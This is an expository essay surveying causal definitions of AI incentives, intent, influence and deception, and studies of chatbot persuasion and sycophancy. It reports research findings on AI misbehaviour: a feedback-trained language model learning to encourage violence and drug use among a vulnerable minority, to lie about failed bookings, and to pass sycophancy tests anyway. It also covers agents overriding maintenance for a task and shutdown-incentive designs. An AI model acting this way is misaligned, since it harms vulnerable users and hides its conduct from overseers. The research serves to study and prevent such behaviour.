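Everitt and colleagues say that a policy *responds* to a variable X if, in at least one setting e, forcing X to some value x would change the decision:

D_x(e) ≠ D(e).

X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. Each policy needs to respond in only one setting. The definition does not average decisions, so changes in opposite directions cannot cancel.

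Suppose an agent sees two fair coins and earns a reward of 1 for correctly reporting whether they differ, answering 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If someone forces the first coin to show heads, the agent still answers 1 half the time, because the second coin is still fair. But the answer changes in every setting where the first coin would have landed tails, so the first coin has a response incentive even though the average answer stays at ½.

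If X has no response incentive, there is an optimal policy whose decision no intervention on X would change in any setting. This is an individual criterion for that one policy, but the trained system may follow a different optimal policy. If two decisions about an applicant give the agent equal utility, a policy that chooses between them by the applicant's gender is as optimal as one that ignores gender. Gender then has no response incentive, although the system may respond to it every time.

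Designers sometimes want an agent to respond to something, such as a shutdown instruction. A response incentive is a weak guarantee of this, since an agent could have one and still obey in only one setting out of a million. Carey therefore uses a stronger condition, obedience, which requires the agent to follow any shutdown instruction it receives.

Everitt and colleagues also show how to rule out response incentives from the causal graph alone. The modeller deletes every arrow into the decision from an observation that carries no information about the utility, given the decision and the agent's other observations. The result is the *minimal reduction* of the graph. A response incentive on X is possible exactly when the minimal reduction still contains a directed path from X to the decision. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Race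 affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these, so its arrow into the prediction is deleted and a response incentive on gender is ruled out. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so a response incentive on race is possible.

Here the arrow from gender disappears, but the path from race through high school to the prediction remains. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes that path. The proof applies to each setting individually, because some optimal policy uses no information from the deleted arrows, and under that policy a variable without a remaining path cannot change the decision in any setting.

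An older concept, the *value of information*, is instead defined by an average: a variable has it if observing the variable would raise the highest expected utility the agent can reach. The two concepts give opposite results in the grade example. Race can have a response incentive but has no value of information when the predictor's inputs include the applicant's high school, because adding race would not improve the predictions. If the high school is not an input, adding race could improve them, but there is no response incentive because none of the inputs depend on race.

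### Instrumental control incentives

An *instrumental control incentive* concerns influence in the other direction, from the agent to the world. Its definition considers a case where the agent makes its usual decision, but X takes the value it would have had under another decision, d. The utility in this case is U_{X_d}(e). For a recommender, the user sees the posts that the agent actually chose, but holds the opinions that other posts would have produced.

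The incentive is present in a given *decision context*, meaning a given set of observations, if under every optimal policy some decision d gives

E[U_{X_d} | context] ≠ E[U | context].

Both sides are averages over the settings that fit what the agent has observed. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early version of the definition and describes the difference between the two sides as an "average natural indirect effect". An indirect effect travels through an intermediate variable, here X. The paper's definition replaced one that ignored what the agent is able to do. Under the older definition, a chess program had an incentive concerning its opponent's immediate resignation even if no move could cause it.

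The absence of an instrumental control incentive is therefore an average criterion, similar to requiring no average effect within each group of settings that look the same to the agent.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) restates the definition without the decision context, which changes how cases are grouped and can change the answer. Suppose a recommender can show a provocative post or nothing, and the post makes every user angry. Half the users are readers and half are arguers, and the recommender can see which type each user is. Readers would click twice on the post if it didn't anger them, but anger reduces this to one click. Arguers have no interest in the post, but anger leads them to click once.

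Posting earns one click from each user, so the agent always posts. If the post had left everyone calm, readers would have clicked twice and arguers not at all. Expected clicks therefore depend on anger in both contexts, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive in each. But averaged over all users, expected clicks are 1 with or without the anger, so the agent has no such incentive under the restated definition.

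The example also shows that an agent can have the incentive without benefiting from its influence. Anger makes readers click less, but the definition only requires the two expectations to differ.

### The matching-coin game

A simple game shows the difference between effects in single cases and instrumental control incentives. The agent sets X to 0 or 1. A fair coin, which the agent cannot see, lands on 0 or 1. The utility is 1 if X matches the coin and 0 otherwise.

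Switching X turns every win into a loss and every loss into a win, so the mean size of the individual effects is 1, the largest possible. But the expected utility is ½ whatever the agent does, and it remains ½ if we hold the decision fixed and switch X, so there is no instrumental control incentive on X.

Small changes to the game create one:

| Version of the game | Highest expected utility | Expected utility after switching X | Incentive on X? |
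|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, unseen | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Coin lands on 1 with probability 0.6, unseen | 0.6 | 0.4 | yes |
| Fair coin, unseen, a match on 1 pays 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Fair coin, seen before choosing | 1 | 0 | yes |

If the unseen coin lands on 1 with probability p, the two expectations differ by |2p − 1|, so they are equal only when p is exactly ½. In the last row, the coin and payoffs are the same as in the original game, and only the agent's knowledge differs. The equality between the expectations is as fragile as in the example of the child who found the mother's diary.

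Designers sometimes aim for this balance. In *utility indifference*, a proposal that Carey reviews, the agent receives an extra reward when someone tells it to shut down, set so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the instruction. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if it carries on and 2 if it shuts down. An extra reward of 8 for shutting down makes the two equal and removes the instrumental control incentive on the instruction.

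But suppose that carrying on would bring either 0 or 20, with equal probability. A shutdown then raises the agent's utility by 10 in the first case and lowers it by 10 in the second. If the agent finds out which case it is in and the bonus stays at 8, it will want to provoke the shutdown instruction in the first case and prevent it in the second. If the designer has overestimated the value of carrying on, and the true expectation is 9, the agent gains on average by getting itself shut down.

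### What a missing path guarantees

A causal graph can rule out an instrumental control incentive without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive on a variable X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility.

Their proof gives more than the definition requires. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X_d(e) = X(e) in every setting. If no path leads from X to the utility, then forcing X to any value leaves the utility unchanged in every setting. In both cases,

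U_{X_d}(e) = U(e) for every e,

and the equality of the two expectations follows. A missing path therefore guarantees that the agent's decision has no effect on its utility through X in any single case. This is true under every policy and for all probabilities and payoffs that fit the graph. In the matching-coin game, by contrast, the path exists and the incentive is absent only because the numbers cancel.

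However, the guarantee concerns the agent's utility, and what it means for X depends on which part of the path is missing. If the decision cannot affect X, the agent leaves X unchanged in every case. If only the link from X to the utility is missing, the agent may change X every time, but those changes don't affect its utility. For recommenders, Carey, Langlois and colleagues suggest removing the link from users' opinions to the utility by rewarding the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions. They see little hope of preventing posts from influencing opinions.

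*MONA* (2025) applies the same result to agents that act over many steps. MONA is a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval of it, but not for later rewards. No path in the graph leads from an action through later states to the quantities the action is meant to increase, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on those states, though the action can still change them. The theorem in *MONA* also states that an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, but the graph alone establishes only that it can have one.

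This is because the path criterion can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one is present. To show that a path allows an incentive, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it. The utility then equals the decision, so the incentive is obvious. Other models with the same graph, such as the matching-coin game, have no incentive. Carey notes that nobody has established how often the incentive is present when the graph allows it. He suggests that a proof might resemble the one showing that statistical dependence is present in almost all models whose graphs permit it.

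Even if such a proof succeeds, it will not show how strong the incentives are. If the coin lands on 1 with probability 0.501, the incentive is present, but the agent's choice changes expected utility by only 0.002, even though it determines whether the agent wins or loses in each single case.

### Intent

Definitions of intent concern why an agent acted as it did. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent that acted to affect something would have had no reason to act if the same result had been guaranteed anyway.

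To apply the definition, we compare the agent's action with a *reference set* of alternatives. We fix some variables at the values they take under the actual action, then suppose the agent takes an alternative instead. The agent intended to affect those variables if some alternative then has at least as high an expected utility as the original action, and fixing fewer variables would not have been enough. The expected utility is an average over all the settings the agent considers possible, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to them.

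Fixing several variables together allows for an agent that has several reasons for acting. In one example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He stops having a reason to plant it only if both deaths are guaranteed, so he intends both. If he cared only about killing Rufus, Sibella's death would be a side effect.

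Ward and colleagues define what an agent intends in particular settings. In their example, a recommender earns utility when a user watches, and some users fall asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent can intend a specific outcome only if it is the best one possible. If a sleeping user yields the most utility, the recommender intends people to watch only when they are asleep, which it cannot bring about. Ward and colleagues instead use the smallest set of settings in which fixing the outcome would make an alternative policy equally good. They prove that an agent never intends an outcome in a setting where every policy would have led to it.

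The label therefore applies to a single case, but a comparison of expected utilities determines which cases receive it. This can give odd results. In the matching-coin game, an agent that chooses 1 over 0 intends nothing, because 0 has the same expected utility. Suppose the agent can also sit out for a utility of 0. Playing X = 1 is worth ½, and sitting out would be worth as much if X were guaranteed to be 1 whenever the coin lands on 1. Guaranteeing X = 1 when the coin lands on 0 would add nothing. So the agent intentionally sets X to 1 when it wins but not when it loses, although it cannot see the coin and makes the same choice in both cases. This fits poorly with a principle that Ward and colleagues adopt, that intent should not depend on success.

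Carey distinguishes two kinds of intent. Let π* be the policy the agent chose, π′ a policy with lower expected utility, and Z a smallest set of variables that satisfies the relevant condition:

- additive intent: π′ would do at least as well as π* if it had π*'s influence on Z, so E_π′[U_{Z_π*}] ≥ E_π*[U];
- subtractive intent: π* would do no better than π′ if it had only π′'s influence on Z, so E_π*[U_{Z_π′}] ≤ E_π′[U].

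Carey shows that additive intent is equivalent to the earlier idea of intending to influence a variable. Additive and subtractive intent can cover different variables. Suppose one switch turns on a large heater and a small one. The large heater alone would warm a room by 2 degrees and the small one by 1, but a thermostat limits the total to 2. With the switch off, guaranteeing that the large heater runs is enough to provide the full 2 degrees, so additive intent covers only the large heater. With the switch on, stopping the large heater still leaves 1 degree of warming, and the benefit disappears only if both heaters stop, so subtractive intent covers both.

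An instrumental control incentive requires only some change in expected utility, however small. In this example, the incentive is present for the large heater and absent for the small one. Both kinds of intent still have the same graphical criterion as the incentive, and the proof again shows that a missing path rules out the effect in every setting.

An observer rarely knows an agent's utility function or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test that contains no expectation. The observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to get help.

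Another of their examples is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues point out that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, or shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. These demonstrations also compare individual replies. Since a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, a changed reply is weak evidence of a changed policy.

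*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) keeps Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to a system's design. Under this version, an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason the algorithm has its structure. This may suit a regulator assessing a training method, but it no longer identifies the cases in which the system caused the outcome on purpose.

### For and against the average

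The average effect is the right quantity for predicting what an agent that maximises expected utility will do. In the matching-coin game, such an agent has no reason to prefer one value of X, and it would give up no utility to keep control of X. If we defined incentives by effects in single cases, the agent would have an incentive here, and we would wrongly predict that it will put effort into controlling X.

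*Instrumental Choices* (2026) measured how often language-model agents took steps such as overriding maintenance or transferring budgets because these helped with a task. They did so in 84 of 1,680 samples, none of them from Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5. When the step was permitted, the rate was 7.6 percentage points lower if the step was no longer useful. This is some evidence that usefulness drives the behaviour, but a difference between two rates does not show which individual runs would have gone differently.

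We can predict the agent's behaviour without protecting the people it affects. Suppose X is a choice between two drugs, the coin is a patient's unknown type, and the patient recovers only if the drug matches their type. The agent is indifferent between the drugs, but its choice determines whether this patient recovers.

The average effect is a good standard for drugs, because someone has to choose one and no policy does better without more information. A rule against affecting the patient in any single case would forbid treatment altogether, when the patient instead needs a test to find out their type. This argument is much weaker for a variable that the agent should leave alone, such as a user's opinion on a political question. If the agent is indifferent about that opinion, nothing in its objective stops the agent from changing it.

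Training creates a further problem because learning algorithms adjust a policy in response to rewards from single episodes. In the matching-coin game, each win with X = 1 makes that choice more likely, and each loss makes it less likely. These adjustments cancel in expectation but rarely in a single training run, so the agent can end up with a firm habit of choosing 1 that could not have been predicted from its incentives.

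### How modelling choices change the answer

Whether an outcome counts as intended depends on which alternative actions we include. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both outcomes if the alternative is having no job, but he intends only to impress her if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents.

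When an agent makes several decisions, an incentive at one can depend on the others. Carey's example is a lock that opens only if both digits are 9. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if the first is 9, but not if the first is 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever the second digit is. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives present under all policies from those present under some, and considers optimal policies separately. If the graph lacks the relevant path, none of these incentives can be present, provided the modeller treats the other decisions as chance events when checking it.

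The choice of variables matters too. Carey, Langlois and colleagues warn that finding no incentive to change one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it. A recommender may have no incentive to change people's opinions but a strong one to change their moods. If the posts that make people angry also make their views more extreme, their opinions change anyway. Researchers can't always avoid these choices by relying on data alone, because some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, a result that Everitt, Fox and colleagues cite in *Incentives from a causal perspective*.

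Carey's most troubling example concerns Q-learning, the method used in the family gridworld. He credits it to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. An agent in state s takes an action d, which leads to a new state s′ and then to a reward. If we model the whole learner as an agent that maximises reward, a path runs from the action through s′ to the reward, so an instrumental control incentive on s′ is possible. This fits the intuition that the learner may benefit from shaping its future surroundings.

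But we can also define the agent as only the part of the program that picks the action with the highest estimated reward, q(s, d). The agent's utility is then this estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action, so no path leads to it through s′. The incentive disappears, and the effect on s′ becomes a side effect, although the program and its behaviour have not changed.

In this second model, changing s′ leaves the agent's utility unchanged in every setting, so even the stronger, individual guarantee holds. But the guarantee offers no protection, because the learner formed its estimates from earlier rewards that did depend on the next state. The learner's influence on s′ can be as finely tuned to the reward as before. Carey mentions methods for deciding which variables should count as decisions by examining the mechanisms behind them, but these also depend on which variables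 the modeller treats as mechanisms.

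## Does removing the incentive to manipulate protect each person?

An agent with no incentive to manipulate people may still change their opinions while pursuing something else. Removing the incentive therefore does not guarantee that the agent leaves anyone unaffected, or even that its effects on different people cancel out.

One method for removing such incentives is to train on a *path-specific objective*, which ignores any effect an action has through a protected variable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed it as a general form of several earlier proposals, including the counterfactual repair for reward learning and rewarding a recommender for the clicks that users' original opinions would have produced.

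### Delicate states

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if it is hard to write a reward for. There is no agreed ranking of political beliefs, for instance, and the law may forbid a trading program to aim at a particular market price. It is manipulable if deliberate action on it can easily end badly. To reward a recommender for giving users the right opinions, someone would have to decide which opinions are right. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt would rather remove any reason the agent has to influence opinions.

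This is safe only if the state has a third property, *stability*, which means that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right way but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. An example can show that a state is unstable, but proving stability seems hard. They treat stability as an empirical matter of degree.

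"Unlikely" could mean unlikely for each user or unlikely for a randomly chosen user. Suppose ordinary posts don't harm 98 users in 100 but push the other two towards a conspiracy theory. Opinions on this platform are then stable for a randomly chosen user, but not for those two.

### How to compute the objective

Here a unit is again a setting e of all the background factors. The designer first picks a default action, ā. To score another action, a, a simulator goes through three steps for each setting:

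1. Run the setting with the default action and record the protected variable, Z_ā(e). This is its natural value.
2. Run the same setting with action a. Wherever a later event or reward depends on the protected variable, use the recorded value instead of the one that a would produce.
3. Add up the rewards to get U(a, Z_ā(e), e).

The agent maximises the mean of this total over all settings. Ordinary training would use U(a, Z_a(e), e), which includes any gain from the action's effect on Z. If the agent acts repeatedly, the simulation also needs an assumption about its later actions. The method relies on a simulator because experiments cannot in general reveal path-specific effects over several steps.

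Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the natural value. The designer can simulate how the variable would develop under a trusted policy, apply a simple rule for how it tends to develop, or freeze it at its starting value. The natural value must not depend on the agent's action, because that would bring the incentive back.

Suppose a recommender chooses between three posts and its reward is the number of clicks over two days. The figures are invented.

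| Post | Clicks with opinions at their natural value | Extra clicks from changed opinions | Effect on opinions | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 5 | 0 | none | 5 | 5 |
| Grievance | 4 | 3 | +1 for everyone | 7 | 4 |
| Scandal | 6 | 0 | +1 for half the users, −1 for the rest | 6 | 6 |

An ordinary agent shows the grievance post, because changed opinions bring in more clicks. The path-specific agent shows the scandal, which changes every user's opinion although the average effect is zero. If the scandal moved everyone up by 1, the agent would fail the average criterion too, and it would still show the scandal, because its score doesn't depend on users' actual opinions.

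The earlier result about missing paths implies that the agent's score in the edited model does not depend on its influence on opinions in any setting. But real users' opinions still depend on what they see, and Farquhar and colleagues say that their agent may systematically affect the protected state as a side effect.

### The person on the path

Their first experiment is a small game in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. The long route is always open, but the ice cream melts before the agent can reach it that way.

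| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, game ends | reward 1, game ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | person falls into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and takes the short way, earning a reward of 10. If the designer freezes the person's position at "on the path", the short way earns nothing, so the path-specific agent takes the long way and earns 1. The researchers also scored both agents with a penalty of 11 for barging, which the training reward left out. With this penalty, the ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent still scores 1.

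In another version, the path-specific agent had a one-in-ten chance of acting at random on each turn. It sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty. These two figures differ only by the penalty, so the person must have ended up in the river in about (1.43 − 0.9)/11 of the runs, or one in twenty.

Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, because the person is in the river anyway and taking the long way would not help them. But the objective gives the agent no reason to pull the person out or to become less clumsy.

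A small change to the map makes the outcome worse. Suppose the short way is open, but so narrow that the agent knocks the person into the river whenever it passes. With the person's position frozen, passing still earns 10, so the agent takes the short way every time. It has no incentive to cause the fall, because the fall doesn't help it.

### The recommender simulation

The second experiment uses a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type has a probability of clicking on each type of article. These preferences are the delicate state. Seeing an article makes users slightly more interested in that type. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. The researchers left loyalty unprotected because they saw nothing wrong with earning it through good service.

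A population of neural networks picked the articles for 2,000 steps and learned from the clicks. Every 10 steps, copies of the best networks replaced the worst. This gives an advantage to networks that make their users more predictable. To remove the incentive, the researchers computed the selection scores with preferences at their natural value, trying each of the three ways of setting that value.

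Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. All three versions slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. Their accuracy was similar, and they took less than 15% extra training time. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender causes faster drift because it shows people the same topics more often. The researchers conclude that preferences in this simulation are not stable, so removing the incentive to manipulate does not make the recommender safe.

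In the experiment, drift is the distance between starting and current preferences. Opposite changes therefore don't cancel, but the measure combines all 10 user types into one number, which is then averaged over the random seeds. Overall drift was lower than under ordinary training, but some user types could still have drifted more.

### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which they credit to Armstrong and Gorman (2021). An agent with no incentive to influence the protected variable may still influence it systematically if that variable carries information about the utility.

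Suppose a post about a new tax makes readers angry and also teaches them the terms of the debate. People who have read it click three times the next day, and everyone else clicks once. The designer wants the agent to have no incentive to influence readers' anger, but doesn't restrict its influence on their knowledge. To compute the post's path-specific score, the agent has to predict how often someone who knows the terms but is calm would click, and the data contain no such person.

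Two models fit the data equally well, so the designer cannot tell which is right. In one, clicks = 1 + 2 × anger, so a calm and knowledgeable user clicks once. In the other, clicks = 1 + 2 × knowledge, and the same user clicks three times. An agent that learns the first model has no reason to show the post, but one that learns the second will show it as readily as an agent without any protection, and all its readers will get angry.

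Even a perfect model would not remove every such link. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a case where the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them. The agent then earns its reward through the user's interest, but always radicalises the user as a side effect.

### Influence compared with the natural course

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence without reference to what the agent gains. They describe a person by a cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how the person rates the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the sequence of states the person would go through if the system did nothing. Over H steps, a policy π influences the person if

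P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction).

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person, even as a side effect. Under this definition, the agent that shows the scandal post has an influence incentive, although it has no instrumental control incentive on opinions. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because many real situations do not appear stable, and they cite the recommender simulation as an example.

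The "same distribution" condition for the absence of influence still allows individual effects, meaning here effects on one possible future of a single person. Suppose that Bob, left alone, would come to support or oppose a proposal depending on chance events, with probability ½ each. A system that reverses his opinion however those events turn out leaves both probabilities at ½. By the definition, it does not influence Bob, although he always ends up with the opposite of the opinion he would otherwise have had.

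In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and gives each one he is shown a rating of −100, but if he came to believe them, he would rate each one +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. Holding Bob's preferences at their natural value prevents this, because every conspiracy theory then counts as −100.

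But judging by natural preferences can also cause influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but never acts on it, and would come to hate being a poet if he became one. An assistant that judges its actions by his natural ambition will push him into poetry because that serves its objective. His change of mind is a side effect, but the actual Derek then rates each further step at −10. Carroll and colleagues list path-specific objectives among the methods that judge actions in roughly this way.

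Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One requires the sequence of cognitive states to have its natural distribution, and in most of their examples the only optimal policy is then to do nothing. Another uses a condition called *unambiguous desirability*. A policy meets it if the person, in every cognitive state they could reach, would rate the policy at least as highly as inaction:

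E[total reward judged by θ | π] ≥ E[total reward judged by θ | inaction], for every θ.

This lets every possible version of the person veto a policy, but each version judges the policy by its expected effect. A policy that helps Bob in nine cases out of ten and harms him in the tenth can therefore still pass.

### Deception in a single case

Definitions of deception are more sensitive to single cases. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested methods based on a definition from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward and three others, 2023). Under this definition, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, the proposition is false, and T believes it but S does not. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently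 if it had observed the proposition to be false.

In their first game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. T sees only whether S defends or retreats, and wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for taking the action it prefers, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. Suppose T attacks only when S retreats. If S always defends, it gets 3 when strong and 2 when weak, an average of 2.9. If it honestly retreats when weak, it gets 3 when strong and 1 when weak, an average of 2.8.

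An agent that maximises its expected utility therefore always defends. T then treats S as strong, which is right nine times out of ten, but S deceives T whenever S is weak. The program that checks for deception goes through every setting and labels a policy deceptive if it finds deception in even one. This criterion is individual, with settings as its units, although the condition about intent still compares expected utilities.

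Sahbane and colleagues compared a path-specific objective, which leaves out S's influence on T's decision, with a *shield*, which rejects any policy that fails the check. Both produced an honest agent in the first game. In a second game, S could earn utility only through T's decisions. The path-specific agent learned nothing there because its objective excluded the benefits of honest advice as well as those of lies, while the shielded agent learned the best honest policy. But a shield can check every setting only in very small games. In larger ones it would have to check a sample and could miss a rare deception.

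| Requirement | Unit | What it requires | Can effects on people cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective (Farquhar and colleagues) | a setting | the agent's score ignores its influence on the protected variable | it does not limit these effects |
| No influence (Carroll and colleagues) | a possible future of one person | cognitive states keep their natural distribution | yes |
| Unambiguous desirability (Carroll and colleagues) | a possible future, judged by each version of one person | every version expects at least as much reward as under inaction | yes, within each version's expectation |
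| No deception (Sahbane and colleagues) | a setting | the agent does not deceive in any setting | no |

### A vulnerable 2%

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training can direct harm at a small minority. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeated this with new conversations and ratings until the ratings stopped improving.

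At first, the model could win over every simulated user by harmful means. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage violence and drug use. It also learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded and to agree with extreme political views.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating almost everyone else appropriately. It scored the same as before training on standard tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity.

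If a model harms 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no harmful conversations (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A standard test can be even more likely to miss the harm, because its prompts may not represent any of the affected users. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against relying on population-level statistics to detect this behaviour.

Mixing in safety data made little difference, even when it was 75% of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking task, the model stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking.

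Training on ratings from paid annotators carries less of this risk because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. With user feedback, it can learn what works on a particular kind of person. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the reverse problem, in which a model trained on average preferences gives poor answers to a subgroup whose preferences differ.

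All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers supplied the clues. The results show that training can find a vulnerable minority if there is one, but not how many real users belong to it.

Later studies examined deployed systems and real people. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports an audit in which language models posed as users with different political leanings but did not state those leanings. ChatGPT and Grok both adjusted their answers to the leaning they inferred. The audit measured the chatbots' answers but not how those answers affected anyone.

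Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing, on average, to take responsibility and repair a relationship. This average does not show how many participants changed.

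### Opinions that move apart

Experiments on political persuasion show how much a single average can hide. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI, describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

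If equal numbers of both groups talked to the chatbot arguing against their candidate, the overall average would move only 1.2 points towards Harris, although the two shifts average 2.7 points in size. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

Each of these figures is an average, and some people in the group may have moved the other way. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) suggests that this can happen, based on conversations between 336 participants and chatbots told to persuade them from a political stance. People with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while those with more extreme views may become entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. However, if someone's view hardens after such a conversation, the conversation may not be the cause, since some people's answers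 would have changed anyway.

Some measures, such as the share of people who change their minds, prevent opposite shifts in opinion from cancelling out. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people were more likely to change their stance in a later discussion with another person if they had first talked to a chatbot that opposed their views than if they had talked to either of two other kinds of chatbot.

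Another measure is attitude extremity, the distance from a neutral position. Rathje and colleagues used it in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect.

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for polarisation on Reddit in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. They scored the wording of 6.9 million posts and comments in the site's largest political forum from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). They then compared the change around ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the change over the same months a year earlier. Relative to the previous year's change, liberal-leaning authors moved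 0.0038 to the left, conservative-leaning authors 0.0033 to the right and neutral authors 0.0004 to the left. The average shift, weighted by the number of observations in each group, is only about 0.0003 to the right.

The evidence that ChatGPT caused this is weak. Around its release, each camp shifted only about 0.0001 to the left. Almost all the estimated polarisation comes from the comparison year, when both camps drifted towards the centre. Wang and colleagues sorted authors into camps by their comments from June to November 2021, which overlaps with the start of the comparison period. People picked for one-sided comments tend to look less one-sided later, with or without ChatGPT. The researchers found no earlier polarisation when they repeated the analysis with other release dates, but this drift could still explain much of the result.

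Other studies find no clear difference between groups. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested whether a chatbot persuades people less if they think it is biased against their party. The reduction was somewhat larger among Democrats than Republicans, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). Even if the average effect is the same in both groups, individuals within each may react differently.

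An average near zero can also describe the difference between two sources of messages rather than an effect on people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared how persuasive messages from language models and humans were. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), though results varied widely between studies. This suggests that models and humans are about equally persuasive on average, but both may still persuade people.

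Evidence on personalised messages is also mixed. According to the review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person, but other large studies found that targeting added little to a strong generic message. Even if targeting adds little on average, it could still have a large effect on a vulnerable 2% of people.

### What the law protects

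The EU AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons". The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

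The condition about the decision compares two potential outcomes for the same person, so it concerns an individual effect. One victim is enough, even if the system has the opposite effect on someone else. The distortion can be the system's objective or only its effect, so a company cannot defend itself simply by showing that the system had no incentive to manipulate. But the ban does not cover a change of opinion that causes no significant harm, and a company could argue that an ordinary side effect is not a purposefully manipulative technique.

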